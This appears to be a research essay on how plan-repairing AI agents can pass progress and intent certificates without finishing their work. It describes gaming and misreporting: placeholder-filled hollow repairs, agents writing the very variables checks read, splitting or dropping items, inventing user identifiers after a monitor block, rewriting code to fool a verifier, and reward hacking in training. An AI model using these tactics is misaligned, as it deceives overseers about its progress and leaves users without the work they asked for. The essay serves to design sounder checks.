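# How plan-repairing AI agents can satisfy progress and intent checks without doing the task

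## Plans, repairs and the certificates that stand in for approval

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools. It can query a database, send a payment or run a script, and it keeps choosing the next tool call until the task ends. Many agents write a plan first and then follow it. In automated planning research, including *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025), a plan is just a sequence of actions, which may be empty. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can run, and effects, which change the state of the world.

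Suppose a company wants an agent to move 1,000 supplier records from an old purchasing system to a new one by 18:00. A manager has approved a plan of eight actions: export the records, validate them, clean them, load them into the new system, reconcile the two systems, correct mismatches, notify the purchasing team and archive the old data. The cleaning tool fails after 400 records. The other 600 must be cleaned before they can be loaded, so the rest of the approved plan can't run as written.

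The agent could throw the plan away and start again from the current state, or it could repair the plan by keeping what still works and changing only the remaining steps that don't. Fox, Gerevini and colleagues compared the two strategies in *Plan stability* (2006). They wrote that an agent might have to replace a plan halfway through because the world has departed from what the planner expected or because the goals have changed. According to Zaidins and colleagues' account of the results, repair produced new plans faster than planning from scratch and with fewer revisions, which matters when somebody has already read and approved the original.

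Plan-repair algorithms differ in which repairs they count as valid. Hierarchical planners break a large task into smaller ones by following a library of recipes, and Zaidins and colleagues prove that three algorithms for repairing such plans solve three different problems. REWRITE accepts a repaired plan only if the library could have produced all of it from the start, including the actions already executed, but it doesn't limit how much the rest may change. SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER try to change only a small part of the plan, and they will retry a failed task from its beginning. If a task expands to *a, b, c* and *c* cannot run after *b*, they may produce *a, b, a′, b′, c′*, which REWRITE rejects because no recipe generates it. SHOPFixer checks the preconditions of both the actions and the recipes above them, while IPyHOPPER checks only those of the actions. What a manager permits by approving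 "any valid repair" therefore depends on the software.

The agent can repair the migration plan in two ways. The first replaces cleaning with three new actions, such as sorting the 600 records by fault, running a different tool on each group and merging the results. The migration then finishes at 17:40 with 1,000 usable records. This is an honest repair because it delivers what the task was for. The second fills the faulty fields of the 600 records with placeholder values so that they load without an error. The migration then finishes at 15:00 with 1,000 records in the new system, but the company cannot pay 600 of its suppliers. This is a hollow repair if it passes the checks, whatever the agent's motive.

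### Approving constraints in place of plans

The manager could read every repaired plan. That would probably work for this plan, but there would be many to read. *Serving Agentic Workflows with a Physical-Plan Compiler and Adaptive Runtime* (2026) describes a runtime that goes into recovery after a tool timeout, a malformed argument or an invocation error, all of which are common in software. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that runs an automated verifier over a language model's plan before the agent calls any tool, and returns the plan for repair if it fails. In its airline customer-service test, only 48.5% of plans passed at the first attempt, and only 23.3% when the model had to write each plan whole, without ready-made sub-plans. Those repairs come before execution, so they are indirect evidence about mid-task failures, but they give some idea of how much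 a human approver would have to read.

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, argue that a person who must approve every action has hardly delegated anything. A fixed plan, however, goes out of date at the first surprise. They propose approving conditions instead. For example, a person can set a total budget without setting a limit for each payment. The agent then picks the amounts and the order, changes course as results come in, and has to show only that each payment keeps the total within budget.

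In such an arrangement, the agent supplies a certificate as evidence, which a program can check against stated conditions without anybody reading the plan. The idea comes from proof-carrying code, which Necula described in 1997. The producer of a program ships it with a proof of safety, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a family that hires a travel agency's agent to arrange three nights in hotels and a visa. The contract caps spending at 2,000 euros, lets the passport go only to the consulate and requires a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10 for any hotel. Every tool call passes through a program named the Airlock. The Airlock itself derives the statement that the call must satisfy, using the contract, models of what the tools do and what the agent can see. The agent attaches a proof, which the Airlock checks before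 either running the call or returning an error.

In the example session, the agent first tries to book a hotel that pays it a commission. No qualifying rating exists, so the statement to be proved is false, no proof of it can pass, and nothing runs. Later a malicious email tells the agent to send the passport to a stranger's address, and that call fails in the same way. Finding a proof may take a long search but checking one is quick, so the untrusted side does the harder work. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes a similar division of labour, using short cryptographic proofs so that the verifier need not re-run the agent's whole computation or see all of its private data.

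A certificate depends on two things that the agent does not supply, the formal description of the tools and the conditions themselves. The search procedure in *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) can certify that no plan exists for a request, but only relative to the compiled model, and the search cannot use a tool output that nobody declared. As for the conditions, Ciliberto and colleagues concede that enforcement cannot fix an agreement whose terms are wrong, and hollow repairs are mostly a problem with the terms.

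### What safety constraints leave out

An agent that did nothing for 30 days would not break any clause of the travel contract. The contract would expire and the family would get back the 300 euros it had put in escrow, but it would not get a holiday.

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives the definitions that explain this. It models an execution as an infinite sequence of states, where an execution that stops repeats its last state forever, and a property as a set of such sequences. A safety property forbids something bad, such as deleting a supplier's bank details. Formally, $P$ is a safety property if every execution $\sigma$ outside $P$ has a finite prefix $\sigma_i$ such that $\sigma_i\beta$ lies outside $P$ for every continuation $\beta$. A violation therefore occurs at a definite point, and nothing afterwards can undo it. A liveness property requires something good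 to happen eventually, such as every record reaching the new system. Formally, $P$ is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states $\alpha$ has some continuation $\beta$ such that $\alpha\beta$ lies in $P$. No finite stretch of execution can refute a liveness property, because the required event could still happen later.

A plan that does nothing satisfies every safety property that all successful migrations satisfy, so adding more constraints of this kind will not exclude it. Its execution repeats the starting state forever, and a successful migration remains possible at every moment. If this execution violated such a property, some finite period of idling would already make the violation unavoidable. Any successful migration that began after that period would then violate the property too, which contradicts the assumption that all successful migrations satisfy it.

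The argument fails when the task has a deadline, because if the task is unfinished at 18:00, no continuation can succeed. "Finished by 18:00" is therefore a safety property. This is of limited help, because someone still has to define "finished", and the hollow repair can count as finished at 15:00 without the task being done.

Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. A full specification of the migration therefore splits into a safety part, which rules out harm, and a liveness part, which requires the migration to finish. Proving the safety part takes an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. To prove liveness, one must show that the agent cannot put off finishing forever. This is usually done with a ranking function, a measure of remaining work that must fall at every step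 and cannot fall forever.

He and colleagues found that agents can follow every rule and still leave most of their tasks unfinished. They tested four models on three benchmarks, and with their system in place no agent broke a rule in any of the twelve combinations. The share of tasks completed ranged from 9.3% (Claude Haiku 4.5 on long jobs with files and documents) to 90.4% (Claude Opus 4.6 on retail orders). The agents presumably failed because the tasks were hard, not because they were gaming the checks.

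One rule in the file-and-document benchmark was a liveness requirement that the agent read a file back after writing it, to confirm the result. A monitor that checks one call at a time can block a write that lacks an earlier read, but it cannot make a later read happen. He et al. therefore verify before execution that every path that ends in success includes the required read, and they check for outstanding obligations when the task completes.

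### Progress, intent and Goodhart's law

A progress certificate is meant to show that execution is moving towards the goal and will reach it. An intent-preservation certificate is meant to show that the repaired plan still serves the purpose for which the manager approved the original, for instance by limiting the plan distance, a measure of how much the new plan differs from the old.

The progress check can be too weak. The property that He and colleagues verify under that name requires that execution can reach every intermediate state of the plan and that each of those states always has at least one open exit, so the plan cannot get stuck. But their plans may end either in an accepting state, with the task done, or in a halting state, where the agent cannot safely go on, and a plan that went straight to a halt would meet both requirements. This is a sensible property to verify for a customer-service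 agent that often has to refuse requests, and their system has other checks too, but it would be far from enough for the migration.

Both repairs of the migration would pass a plausible set of safety constraints, because neither deletes anything, sends supplier data outside the company or loads a record with an empty required field. The author of the constraints could have forbidden placeholders, but only by thinking of them in advance. A simple measure of progress does not favour the honest repair either. The count of uncleaned records falls to zero under both repairs, and it does so hours earlier under the hollow one.

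This is Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The count of uncleaned records tracks the remaining work as long as cleaning is the only way to lower it. Once approval depends on the count, other ways of lowering it start to matter. Theorists have since modelled this pressure formally.

"Gaming" a check has to cover unintentional behavior as well as scheming. An agent may work out what the check measures and exploit it on purpose. Training may have rewarded plans that passed, so that the agent fills blanks out of habit. Or the agent may be bad at the job and mistake a placeholder for a cleaned value. The certificate fails in the same way in all three cases, with 600 useless records and a valid proof. By design, Ciliberto and colleagues' Airlock stops the self-interested booking and the hijacked email without finding out why the agent made either request.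 That is the right approach for writing a check, but predicting what agents will do next also requires knowing the cause, because an incompetent agent may improve with a better model while a scheming one may get worse. Evidence that agents pass checks without doing the task therefore has to identify which cause it shows.

### What enforcement systems did in 2026

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the behaviour of language-model agents, drawn from a search of six databases in May 2026. Among other things, it examines what enforcement systems do when a plan breaks a rule. With one exception, the systems block the action, log it and continue, or abort the task. None generates a new section of the plan that meets the constraints and continues towards the goal.

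The exception is Agent-C, by Kamath and colleagues, which replaces a single offending tool call with a compliant one while the model is still generating it. Dantas and colleagues report that this raised GPT-5's conformance from 83.7% to 100% and, unusually, also raised its task completion from 66.1% to 70.6%. But Agent-C does not rebuild the steps that follow. The survey therefore lists verified replanning among ten open problems and proposes plan repair as one way to address it. Part of the difficulty is that repair algorithms work on formal plans while agents write theirs in prose, so plan repair would need reliable translation in both directions.

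Blocking unsafe actions without replanning may keep agents from completing their tasks. In a study by Sah, Srivastava and colleagues that the survey emphasizes, a monitor on simulated customer-service tasks intercepted up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor stopped them at an authentication step, they invented user identifiers and tried again. Dantas and colleagues take this as an example of Goodhart's law, with agents optimizing compliance in place of the task. The label fits only loosely, because an agent that invents a user identifier is trying to finish the task despite the check, not to score well on the check. The survey also offers a more mundane hypothesis, which no study in its corpus has tested: models see few training histories in which an action has just been refused, so they err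 more after each refusal, and the errors compound.

Dantas and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is thin. The 94% and 5% figures come from one study of two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, and they rate the certainty of those figures "Very Low", the lowest rating on their scale. A single reviewer screened the papers originally, and when three of them later screened the results of a repeated search, they found 11 relevant records missing from the corpus. The lack of verified repair for agents' plans is therefore a finding about 38 studies and a fair guess about the field.

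Two systems outside that corpus already do part of this. He et al. let the planner revise a rejected plan up to eight times, and when the monitor blocks a call during execution, the agent can look up the remaining branches of the verified plan. If no branch is left, the agent falls back on its own reasoning. The monitor still checks each improvised call against the rules, but the agent no longer has a verified route to the goal. A migration agent with a broken cleaning tool could easily end up in that position.

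*GAVEL* (2026) comes closer to a certificate for the repaired plan. Its validator simulates a candidate plan on a model of the world and reports actions that cannot run, safety violations and goal conditions left unmet at the end. When the world model makes the fix clear, such as adding a navigation step because an object is out of reach, the system edits the plan and validates it again. Otherwise, it returns the validator's report to the language model. The idle plan cannot pass the check for unmet goals, but whether the hollow repair can depends on how the goal is written. If the condition is "every record is marked migrated", the repair can pass by marking the records without migrating them.

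## Choosing a progress measure that falls only when work is done

An idle agent fails a progress check if the check requires every step to lower some measure of the remaining work. Floyd introduced such measures, called ranking functions, in 1967 to prove that programs terminate. In *Automated Approach for Solving Infinite-state Polynomial Reachability Games*, Chatterjee, Goharshady and colleagues (2026) restate the usual definition, in which the function is never negative in a state the program can reach and falls by at least 1 at every step until the program ends.

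For a plan, let $T$ be the set of states that satisfy the target condition and let $\varepsilon > 0$ be the minimum fall. A function $f$ from states to real numbers is a ranking function if

- $f(s) \ge 0$ for every reachable state $s$, and
- $f(s') \le f(s) - \varepsilon$ for every step from a reachable state $s$ outside $T$ to a state $s'$.

Suppose the agent has taken $n$ steps from $s_0$ and was outside $T$ before each one. Each step lowered $f$ by at least $\varepsilon$, so $f(s_n) \le f(s_0) - n\varepsilon$. Since $f(s_n)$ cannot be negative, $n \le f(s_0)/\varepsilon$, and the agent must reach $T$ within that many steps. The agent cannot meet the progress requirement by stopping early, because $f$ then stays the same.

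Suppose the migration agent has loaded the 400 clean records and marked them "migrated". Let $f$ count the records without that mark, and let $T$ be the set of states in which every record has it. Then $f$ starts at 600, and if every step marks at least one more record, at most 600 steps remain.

The proof shows only that the plan reaches the target condition. The hollow repair writes a placeholder into the faulty field of a record, loads the record and marks it, and does this 600 times. Each step lowers $f$ by exactly 1, so the repair's certificate is valid, and a better proof checker would not reject it.

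Worse, the same count rejects the honest repair, which begins by sorting the 600 records by fault. Sorting marks nothing, so $f$ stays at 600 for a step. The usual fix is a measure with several components. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, accepts tuples as measures and compares them component by component, so a fall in an earlier component outweighs any rise in a later one. For the migration, the measure could be the pair $(r, p)$, where $r$ is the number of unmarked records and $p$ is the number of preparatory actions left before the next record. Sorting lowers $p$, and marking a record lowers $r$, which allows $p$ to rise again.

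A pair of this kind still guarantees arrival, but its starting value no longer limits the number of steps, because $p$ can rise to any number each time $r$ falls. The rules would let an agent announce a million preparatory actions before the next record. If the manager caps $p$ at 9, the single number $10r + p$ can replace the pair. It falls by 1 when $p$ falls, and by at least 1 when $r$ falls, even if $p$ jumps from 0 to 9. The agent then has at most 6,009 steps left.

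### Steps that the agent does not choose

Tools fail, and other people change the data while the agent is working. Chatterjee and colleagues extend ranking functions to this situation by treating it as a game in which one player tries to reach a target and an opponent tries to prevent it. Every possible move must lower $f$ by at least 1 on the opponent's turn, and at least one must do so on the player's turn. If such a function exists, the player can always win by choosing moves that lower it.

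With the agent as the player and the tools as the opponent, the certificate proves that the agent can finish the task no matter what the tools do, but not that it will. The runtime therefore also has to check that each step the agent takes lowers the progress measure.

In one of Chatterjee and colleagues' examples, the opponent sets a counter once, to any number, and the player then subtracts 1 at a time until the counter is negative. The player always wins, but no ranking function exists, because its starting value would have to be at least $n$ for every whole number $n$, and no finite value is. The migration has the same problem if the purchasing team may add any number of suppliers to the old system before the export. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that the problem disappears when the opponent has only finitely many options at each step, so it is enough to cap the number of new suppliers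 or to freeze additions before the agent certifies anything.

Blondin, Esparza and colleagues (2020) use a weaker certificate in *Checking Qualitative Liveness Properties of Replicated Systems with Stochastic Scheduling*. It requires only that from every unfinished state *some* sequence of steps leads to a lower value. They prove that this is sufficient for systems in which a random scheduler picks the next step, every possible step has a nonzero chance, and only finitely many states are reachable. Such a system will eventually follow a path to a lower value. An agent, however, picks its own steps and can avoid that path indefinitely. An agent that does nothing still satisfies the requirement, so this certificate is the wrong one for an agent's plan, even though it looks much like the standard one.

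### Measures that fall without arriving

Some flaws break the proof itself. The simplest is failing to require a minimum fall between reports. Suppose the agent reports the share of the work that remains, and the reports read 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Every report is lower than the one before and none is negative, but after $n$ halvings the share is $2^{-n}$, which is never zero. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* that the ordinary "less than" relation allows such endless descents over the rational and real numbers but not over the natural numbers. A computer that stores the share as a standard 64-bit number would round it to zero after about a thousand halvings, but that zero would not show that the work on suppliers was finished. The remedy is to fix the minimum fall $\varepsilon$ in advance or to count whole records.

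An unreliable tool may not reduce the measure by a minimum amount at every step. Zhong and Zhu (2026) prove in *AI Harness* that if the measure falls by at least $\delta$ in expectation from every unfinished state, the expected time to the goal is at most the starting value divided by $\delta$. A tool that fixes any given record with probability 0.8 per call would therefore clear 600 records in at most 750 calls on average. The condition has to hold in every unfinished state, so a success rate averaged over the whole batch does not establish it. If the tool can never fix the last 50 records, the expected fall is zero once only those remain, and the bound does not apply.

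An agent can also lower the percentage of work remaining by enlarging the list. If 600 of 1,000 records are unfinished, 60% of the work remains. Suppose the agent then splits each of the 400 finished records into 20 finished field-level items. The list now has 8,600 items, of which 600 are unfinished, so the percentage falls to about 7% although the agent hasn't cleaned anything. More splitting would lower the percentage further, but never to zero.

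Fixing the weight of each record at approval stops this, because the pieces of a record then share the weight of the whole. But a record's weight should come off only when the whole record passes. Suppose 600 supplier records each have 12 faulty fields worth 1/12 each, and the agent fills in the eleven easy ones and leaves out the bank account number. The measure falls from 600 to 50, and the company still can't pay any suppliers. The agent will get stuck at 50, so the proof is still correct, but anyone using the measure to decide whether to let the agent continue has been misled for most of the run.

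Reopening finished items also breaks the argument, but only if the check misses the resulting rise in the measure. A count of unfinished records goes up by 1 when the agent reopens one, so a check on every step would reject that step. The check can miss the rise if it counts only completions, or if each repair comes with a new certificate. Suppose a repair cleans 300 of the 600 records before its tool fails. The next repair reopens those 300 so that a different tool can treat the whole batch alike, and its certificate starts again from 600. That tool also fails halfway. Every certificate contains a valid proof about its own plan, but the agent abandons each plan before finishing it. If this keeps happening, the migration never ends.

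To prevent this, the measure for a repaired plan has to start no higher than where it stopped for the previous plan. The set of unfinished records is a stricter measure than their count. Dafny treats one set as smaller than another only if it is a strict subset, so a record that has left the set can never return. A count would still fall if the agent finished two records and reopened one in the same step.

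The strict version doesn't let the agent reopen finished records, but the migration plan includes a reconciliation step that is supposed to find mistakes in them. Allowing a fixed number of reopenings solves this. Let $b$ be the number of reopenings left and use $r + 2b$ as the measure. Finishing a record lowers it by 1. Reopening one raises $r$ by 1 and lowers $2b$ by 2, so the total also falls by 1. With 600 unfinished records and 20 permitted reopenings, the agent can take at most 640 steps and correct up to 20 of its own mistakes. A limit on the number of repair attempts serves a similar purpose more crudely and should be grouped with deadlines.

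### Valid proofs about the wrong quantity

Other flaws leave the proof valid, so the measure still falls to zero in the promised number of steps, but it no longer measures the work.

The most direct way for an agent to lower a progress measure without doing the work is to write the variable the check reads. If $f$ counts records without the mark "migrated" and the agent sets the mark, then $f$ falls each time the agent marks a record, whether or not the record was migrated. The remedy is to take the measurement from somewhere the agent can't write.

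In *When May an Agent Stop?*, Liu (2026) built a check of this kind that runs when an agent claims to be finished. A trusted list, which the agent cannot edit during the run, names the parts the answer must have. Every tool call leaves a receipt in a ledger. The agent must cite receipts for each required value, and a deterministic program recomputes the value from them. If anything is missing or out of scope, or if a recomputed value differs from the agent's, the agent must continue.

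Liu compared this with an existing controller that has more permissive rules for accepting completion. In runs that started from unfinished work, the controller let the agent stop without support in 40 of 66 cases, compared with none of 66 with the receipts. The stricter check did not reduce useful work. With it, the agent completed tasks with support in 97 of 132 runs, compared with 92 under the existing controller, and took about one extra decision turn per run. Having another language model read the whole record of the run was a poor substitute, since it accepted 18 of the 66 premature stops and failed to stop in 21 of 66 runs where the work was already done.

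The tasks were synthetic lookups and calculations, and Liu injected the faults deliberately, so the rates are weak evidence of how often agents stop early in practice. The comparison also left out the two tasks that challenged the system's assumptions that the list of requirements is adequate and that the software recording the receipts is trustworthy. Liu states that the check fails without these assumptions.

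In the migration, a receipt would be a record that the checker reads back from the new purchasing system. This catches an agent that sets the mark without loading anything, but it doesn't catch placeholders such as "00000000", because the checker can read those back too. The target condition therefore has to test whether the end state is usable, for instance by having the payment system validate the bank details of all 1,000 suppliers in a trial run. Writing such a condition without leaving new gaps is a general problem with formal goals.

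A measure can also fall because items leave the list. An agent can lower the count by 200 by classifying 200 difficult suppliers as "inactive" and dropping them. Sometimes that is correct, because old purchasing systems are full of duplicates. It is safer for the manager to fix the list at approval. The agent can then mark a supplier as "excluded", but that supplier counts as unfinished until someone other than the agent confirms the exclusion.

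Coding agents already work from lists like this. In an Anthropic experiment, one agent broke a product specification into a task list and another implemented the features one at a time. The list for one project had more than 200 features, each with test steps and initially marked "passes: false", according to *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development*, a summary of the work by the machine-learning tools company ZenML. Anthropic kept the list in JSON, a structured data format, because the model was less likely to alter or delete entries there, and instructed the model that removing or editing tests was unacceptable.

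The number of entries still marked "false" is effectively a ranking function, but an instruction not to delete entries only makes deletion less likely. A fingerprint of the original list, stored out of the agent's reach, would reveal any change, but it would not stop the agent from judging for itself when a feature passes. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, another summary of the same work, reports that agents often marked features complete without checking them from end to end, for example by running unit tests while the user interface was broken. This could well be haste or incompetence, but in either case the count falls before the work is done.

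The loosest arrangement lets the agent choose its progress measure after it has repaired the plan. Let $f$ be the number of actions left in the new plan. It is never negative, falls by 1 with each action, and reaches zero at the end. Every finite plan therefore passes, including one that archives the old data, notifies the purchasing team and stops. This is unavoidable because every deterministic program that terminates has a ranking function, which is a measure of this kind, as Li and colleagues note. The existence of some measure proves that the plan ends, but not in what state. So at least the target condition must be fixed before the repair.

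### Staying safe by stalling

Zhong and Zhu make the gap between safety and progress precise for a runtime that sits between a language model and its tools. The model proposes an action, and the runtime decides whether to execute, change, delay or refuse it. The runtime can observe what the tool did only after that decision.

They define two certificates for this arrangement. One shows that the runtime can keep the system within its safe states indefinitely, whatever the model proposes and whatever the tools do within stated limits. The other shows that the runtime can also reach a confirmed goal within a fixed number of steps. The construction of this progress certificate starts with $R_0$, the set of situations in which the runtime has confirmed the goal. $R_1$ adds every safe situation from which some runtime action leads into $R_0$ on every possible outcome. The process repeats with each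 enlarged set until there are no new situations to add. A situation's rank is the number of the round in which it was added, and a runtime that always picks an action leading to a lower rank reaches the goal in at most as many steps as the rank of its starting situation. The rank is a ranking function computed backwards from the goal.

Some situations are safe forever but never enter any round. A runtime in one of them can keep refusing or delaying without breaking a rule, but it has no guaranteed route to the goal. In the migration, for example, the runtime might be unable to determine which purchasing system currently holds the official records. Writing to the wrong one would break a rule, so the runtime writes to neither, and its safety certificate is still valid at 18:00.

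Zhong and Zhu built a small version of this case. Models from three families (DeepSeek, Qwen and GPT-4) proposed sequences of two, four or six updates. The runtime could hold each update or send it to either of two databases, only one of which was authoritative at any moment. The tool acknowledged every update the same way, whether or not it had saved it. They ran 1,800 episodes, 450 for each of four versions of the runtime, and report results for the 428 episodes per version in which the model's proposals stayed within the assumed range.

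| Runtime | Rule violations | Updates all made | Completion confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0 of 428 | 428 | 428 |
| Cannot see which database is authoritative | 0 of 428 | 0 | 0 |
| Can write to only one database | 0 of 428 | 410 | 410 |
| Cannot read back the result | 0 of 428 | 410 | Impossible to certify |

The four runtimes rate equally on rule violations alone. The runtime that could not determine which database was authoritative held the first update in every episode and never finished a task. The runtime without readback completed the updates in 410 episodes but could not distinguish those episodes from the other 18.

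These results check the theory against an implementation and don't measure how real agents behave. The blind runtime was programmed to hold, and a second attempt at a failed update was guaranteed to succeed. A task of six updates could therefore take at most 12 attempts, and the longest run took 12.

The 22 episodes left out of each group matter more here. Zhong and Zhu's model assumes that every proposal completes exactly one unfinished update and that the agent proposes to finish only when none remain. Repeating a completed update, declaring the job finished too early or proposing something invalid counts as leaving the assumed range and ends the episode. This is a reasonable way to isolate the runtime, but it assumes away two of the ways an agent might game a progress measure, so the guarantee of reaching the goal covers only agents that don't try them. The paper's goal condition is better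 protected. It requires both an empty list of unfinished updates and a readback from the authoritative database, so a premature claim of success wouldn't count.

### Letting a language model write the measure

Finding a ranking function by hand is hard, and the honest migration repair already needed a pair of numbers instead of a simple count. It would help if the agent could propose the function, and Li and colleagues show that language models have become good at this when something else checks the result.

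The RAINFALL system gives a language model a C program that contains a loop. The model fills in four marked gaps with a measure and with assertions that the measure falls, stays non-negative and reaches its limit only when the loop ends. An automatic verifier then tries to prove the assertions. If that fails, the model receives the reason and tries again, up to five times. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, RAINFALL found verified measures for 333 of 358 programs, 22 more than PROTON, the tool that won the termination category of the 2026 software verification competition. RAINFALL found 302 of the 333 on the first attempt.

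In one example, a loop runs while $x$ is positive, and each pass subtracts $y$ from $x$ and then adds 1 to $y$. Since $y$ may start out negative, $x$ can rise before it falls, so $x$ alone is not a valid measure. A correct answer has two phases. In the first, $-y$ falls until it is negative, and in the second, $x$ falls. One incorrect candidate from the model used $x$ alone and changed the program so that the loop subtracted 1 from $x$ each time. Its proof was valid for the altered program, not the original. Another candidate had both phases but did not require $x$ to fall in the second, so a loop that runs forever could have satisfied its assertions.

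Li and colleagues counted how often each check caught a problem on 170 of the programs. A comparison with the original code caught 3 altered programs, a check for missing conditions caught 16 incomplete sets of assertions, and the verifier caught 5 false ones. Li and colleagues describe the comparison as a guard against "potential cheating", but the results don't show why the model rewrote code it had been explicitly told to leave alone. The reason makes no difference to a certificate. The verifier checks only the submitted program, so it would have accepted the rewritten loop.

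Plan repair is harder to protect in this way because the agent is supposed to change the plan, whereas RAINFALL can compare the submitted program with the original because nobody has asked the model to change it. For plan repair, the comparison has to cover whatever should stay the same: the list of records, the target condition, the description of what each tool does and the source of each measurement. If these are fixed and a program checks the proof, letting the agent write $f$ does little harm, since a poor $f$ will fail the check and one that passes can only prove that the plan reaches a target the agent didn't choose.

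The rules for the proof also need protection from the agent. According to *Specifications*, a chapter of the Dafny language's manual, a programmer can write "decreases *" to skip the termination proof for a loop or a method, and any method that calls it must then declare that it may not terminate either. This exemption makes sense for a server meant to run forever, but an agent that could add it to its own repaired plan could skip the progress check without having to game the measure.

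A strict checker will also reject some genuine repairs. RAINFALL failed on 9 of the 170 programs. For at least 3 of them, the model had found a valid measure that the verifier could not confirm in 60 seconds but did confirm when given 600. A failed certificate may therefore mean only that the proof was too slow to check, so a manager who treats every failure as a hollow repair will reject some good work.

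## How agents behave when progress is scored or self-reported

A flaw in a progress measure matters only if agents run into it. That can happen during training, when developers reward steps that a progress score rates highly and the model repeats whatever earned the reward. It can also happen in deployment, when the runtime's only evidence of progress is the agent's own report. Training experiments show fairly clearly that models exploit progress scores. Studies of self-reports find that the reports are often wrong, but mostly don't establish why.

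### Paying for steps towards the goal

The problem is older than language models. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns to favor those that earn reward. The cyclist had to keep its balance and ride to a distant goal. An untrained cyclist almost never reaches the goal by chance, so they added a reward for riding towards it, but no penalty for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles near the start, because it collected the reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

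A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell worked out which extra rewards are safe to add. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which is higher the closer the state is to the goal. For a step from $s$ to $s'$, the extra reward is

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. They proved that adding $F$ never changes which ways of acting are best. They also proved that for any extra reward of a different form there is some task in which it misleads the learner.

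To see what happens to the cyclist, set $\gamma = 1$ and consider a loop through the states $s_0, s_1, s_2$ and back to $s_0$. The extra reward for the whole loop is

$$[\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + [\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + [\Phi(s_0) - \Phi(s_2)] = 0.$$

Each potential is added once and subtracted once, so a loop of any length gives no net reward. The cyclist loses as much reward riding away from the goal as it gained riding toward it.

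Setting $\Phi = -f$ turns a measure of remaining work $f$, such as a ranking function, into a potential. With $\gamma = 1$, the extra reward for a step is then $f(s) - f(s')$, the amount of work the step removed. Cleaning a record adds 1 point and reopening it subtracts 1, so an agent gains nothing by repeatedly cleaning and reopening the same record.

The theorem doesn't correct a bad original reward. If that reward is for having all records marked "migrated", placeholders earn as much as clean data, with or without the extra reward. An agent that cleans 550 of its 600 records and then quits keeps its 550 points, because there is no later step on which to lose them. Setting the potential to zero at the end of every run fixes this. Quitting then earns the remaining 50 points too, so every run that ends collects 600 points in total, and only the original reward can favor finishing the job.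 The potential also has to depend on the state of the task, so a score for how good a step looks doesn't qualify.

### Language models trained on step scores

Scores of this kind are now common in training language models to reason. A model solves a mathematics problem in steps, and a second model, called a process reward model, scores each step. As with the cyclist's reward, a step that looks good earns points that are not deducted later.

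Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained such a scorer on steps that people had labeled right or wrong, then used it to train three small models on about 8,000 problems. The standard method credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all the steps after it. In one response from training, the first three steps set out an approach and scored well, while the six steps of actual solution contained errors and scored badly. The update made steps like the first three more likely and the erroneous steps less likely. Over many problems, the model learned to describe how it would solve a problem without solving it. Training collapsed at the 25th training step, and by the 80th the main model averaged about 30% on five benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training.

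To fix this, Cheng and colleagues valued a response by its lowest-scoring step instead of the sum of its step scores, so adding good-looking steps earned nothing. Training stayed stable for more than 200 training steps. The best saved version of the model averaged 49.3%, slightly better than the 48.3% from rewarding only correct final answers, so step scores can be useful.

The fix delayed the gaming but didn't prevent it. Around training step 270, the share of correct answers fell sharply while the step scores kept rising. The model had begun to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to return nothing. The scorer reads from left to right and rates each step without seeing whether anything follows, so it found no mathematical error to penalize in a reply like "Thank you". Cheng and colleagues saw this in every experiment that relied on step scores alone. When they also supplied correct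 final answers for about 10% of the problems, training stayed stable and the average rose to 53.3%.

Even this mixture failed in a run with doubled step rewards. From step 361, some responses that the answer checker marked as correct were long and highly repetitive, and training collapsed within five steps. Cheng and colleagues then withheld the reward from responses that a repetition detector flagged, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

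Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, show how much depends on the exact formula. Their scorer marks each of the $n$ steps in a solution as correct or incorrect and then gives a verdict $y$ on the whole, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. One version of the reward was

$$0.4 \cdot \frac{k}{n} + 0.6 \cdot y,$$

where $k$ is the number of steps marked correct. Suppose a solution has five steps, one of them wrong. The first term is then worth $0.4 \times 4/5 = 0.32$. If the model splits each of the four correct steps into four smaller ones, the term rises to $0.4 \times 16/17 \approx 0.38$, although the mathematics is the same and the error is still there. The trained model did something like this. A problem that it had solved in 19 steps early in training took 39 steps later on, with simple additions spread over several steps. This version of the reward gave the worst results of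 the four that Rahman and colleagues tested. An agent that splits finished records into field-level items to lower the percentage of work remaining would be using the same trick.

Another version divided the reward for each step by the number of steps, then compared the result with the average over all steps in all 16 attempts at the problem. A correct step in a ten-step solution earned 0.1, while a solution written as one step could earn 1. Without a penalty for doing so, the model put its whole solution into a single step.

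The model also gamed the overall verdict when Rahman and colleagues placed no limits on the format of an answer. It attempted the given problem, then appended an unrelated one that it could solve. The scorer gave full marks for the appended problem, and accuracy on test problems dropped to almost zero. Requiring exactly one answer, with nothing after it, stopped this. With that rule, training on the verdict alone reached an average of 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training on known correct answers.

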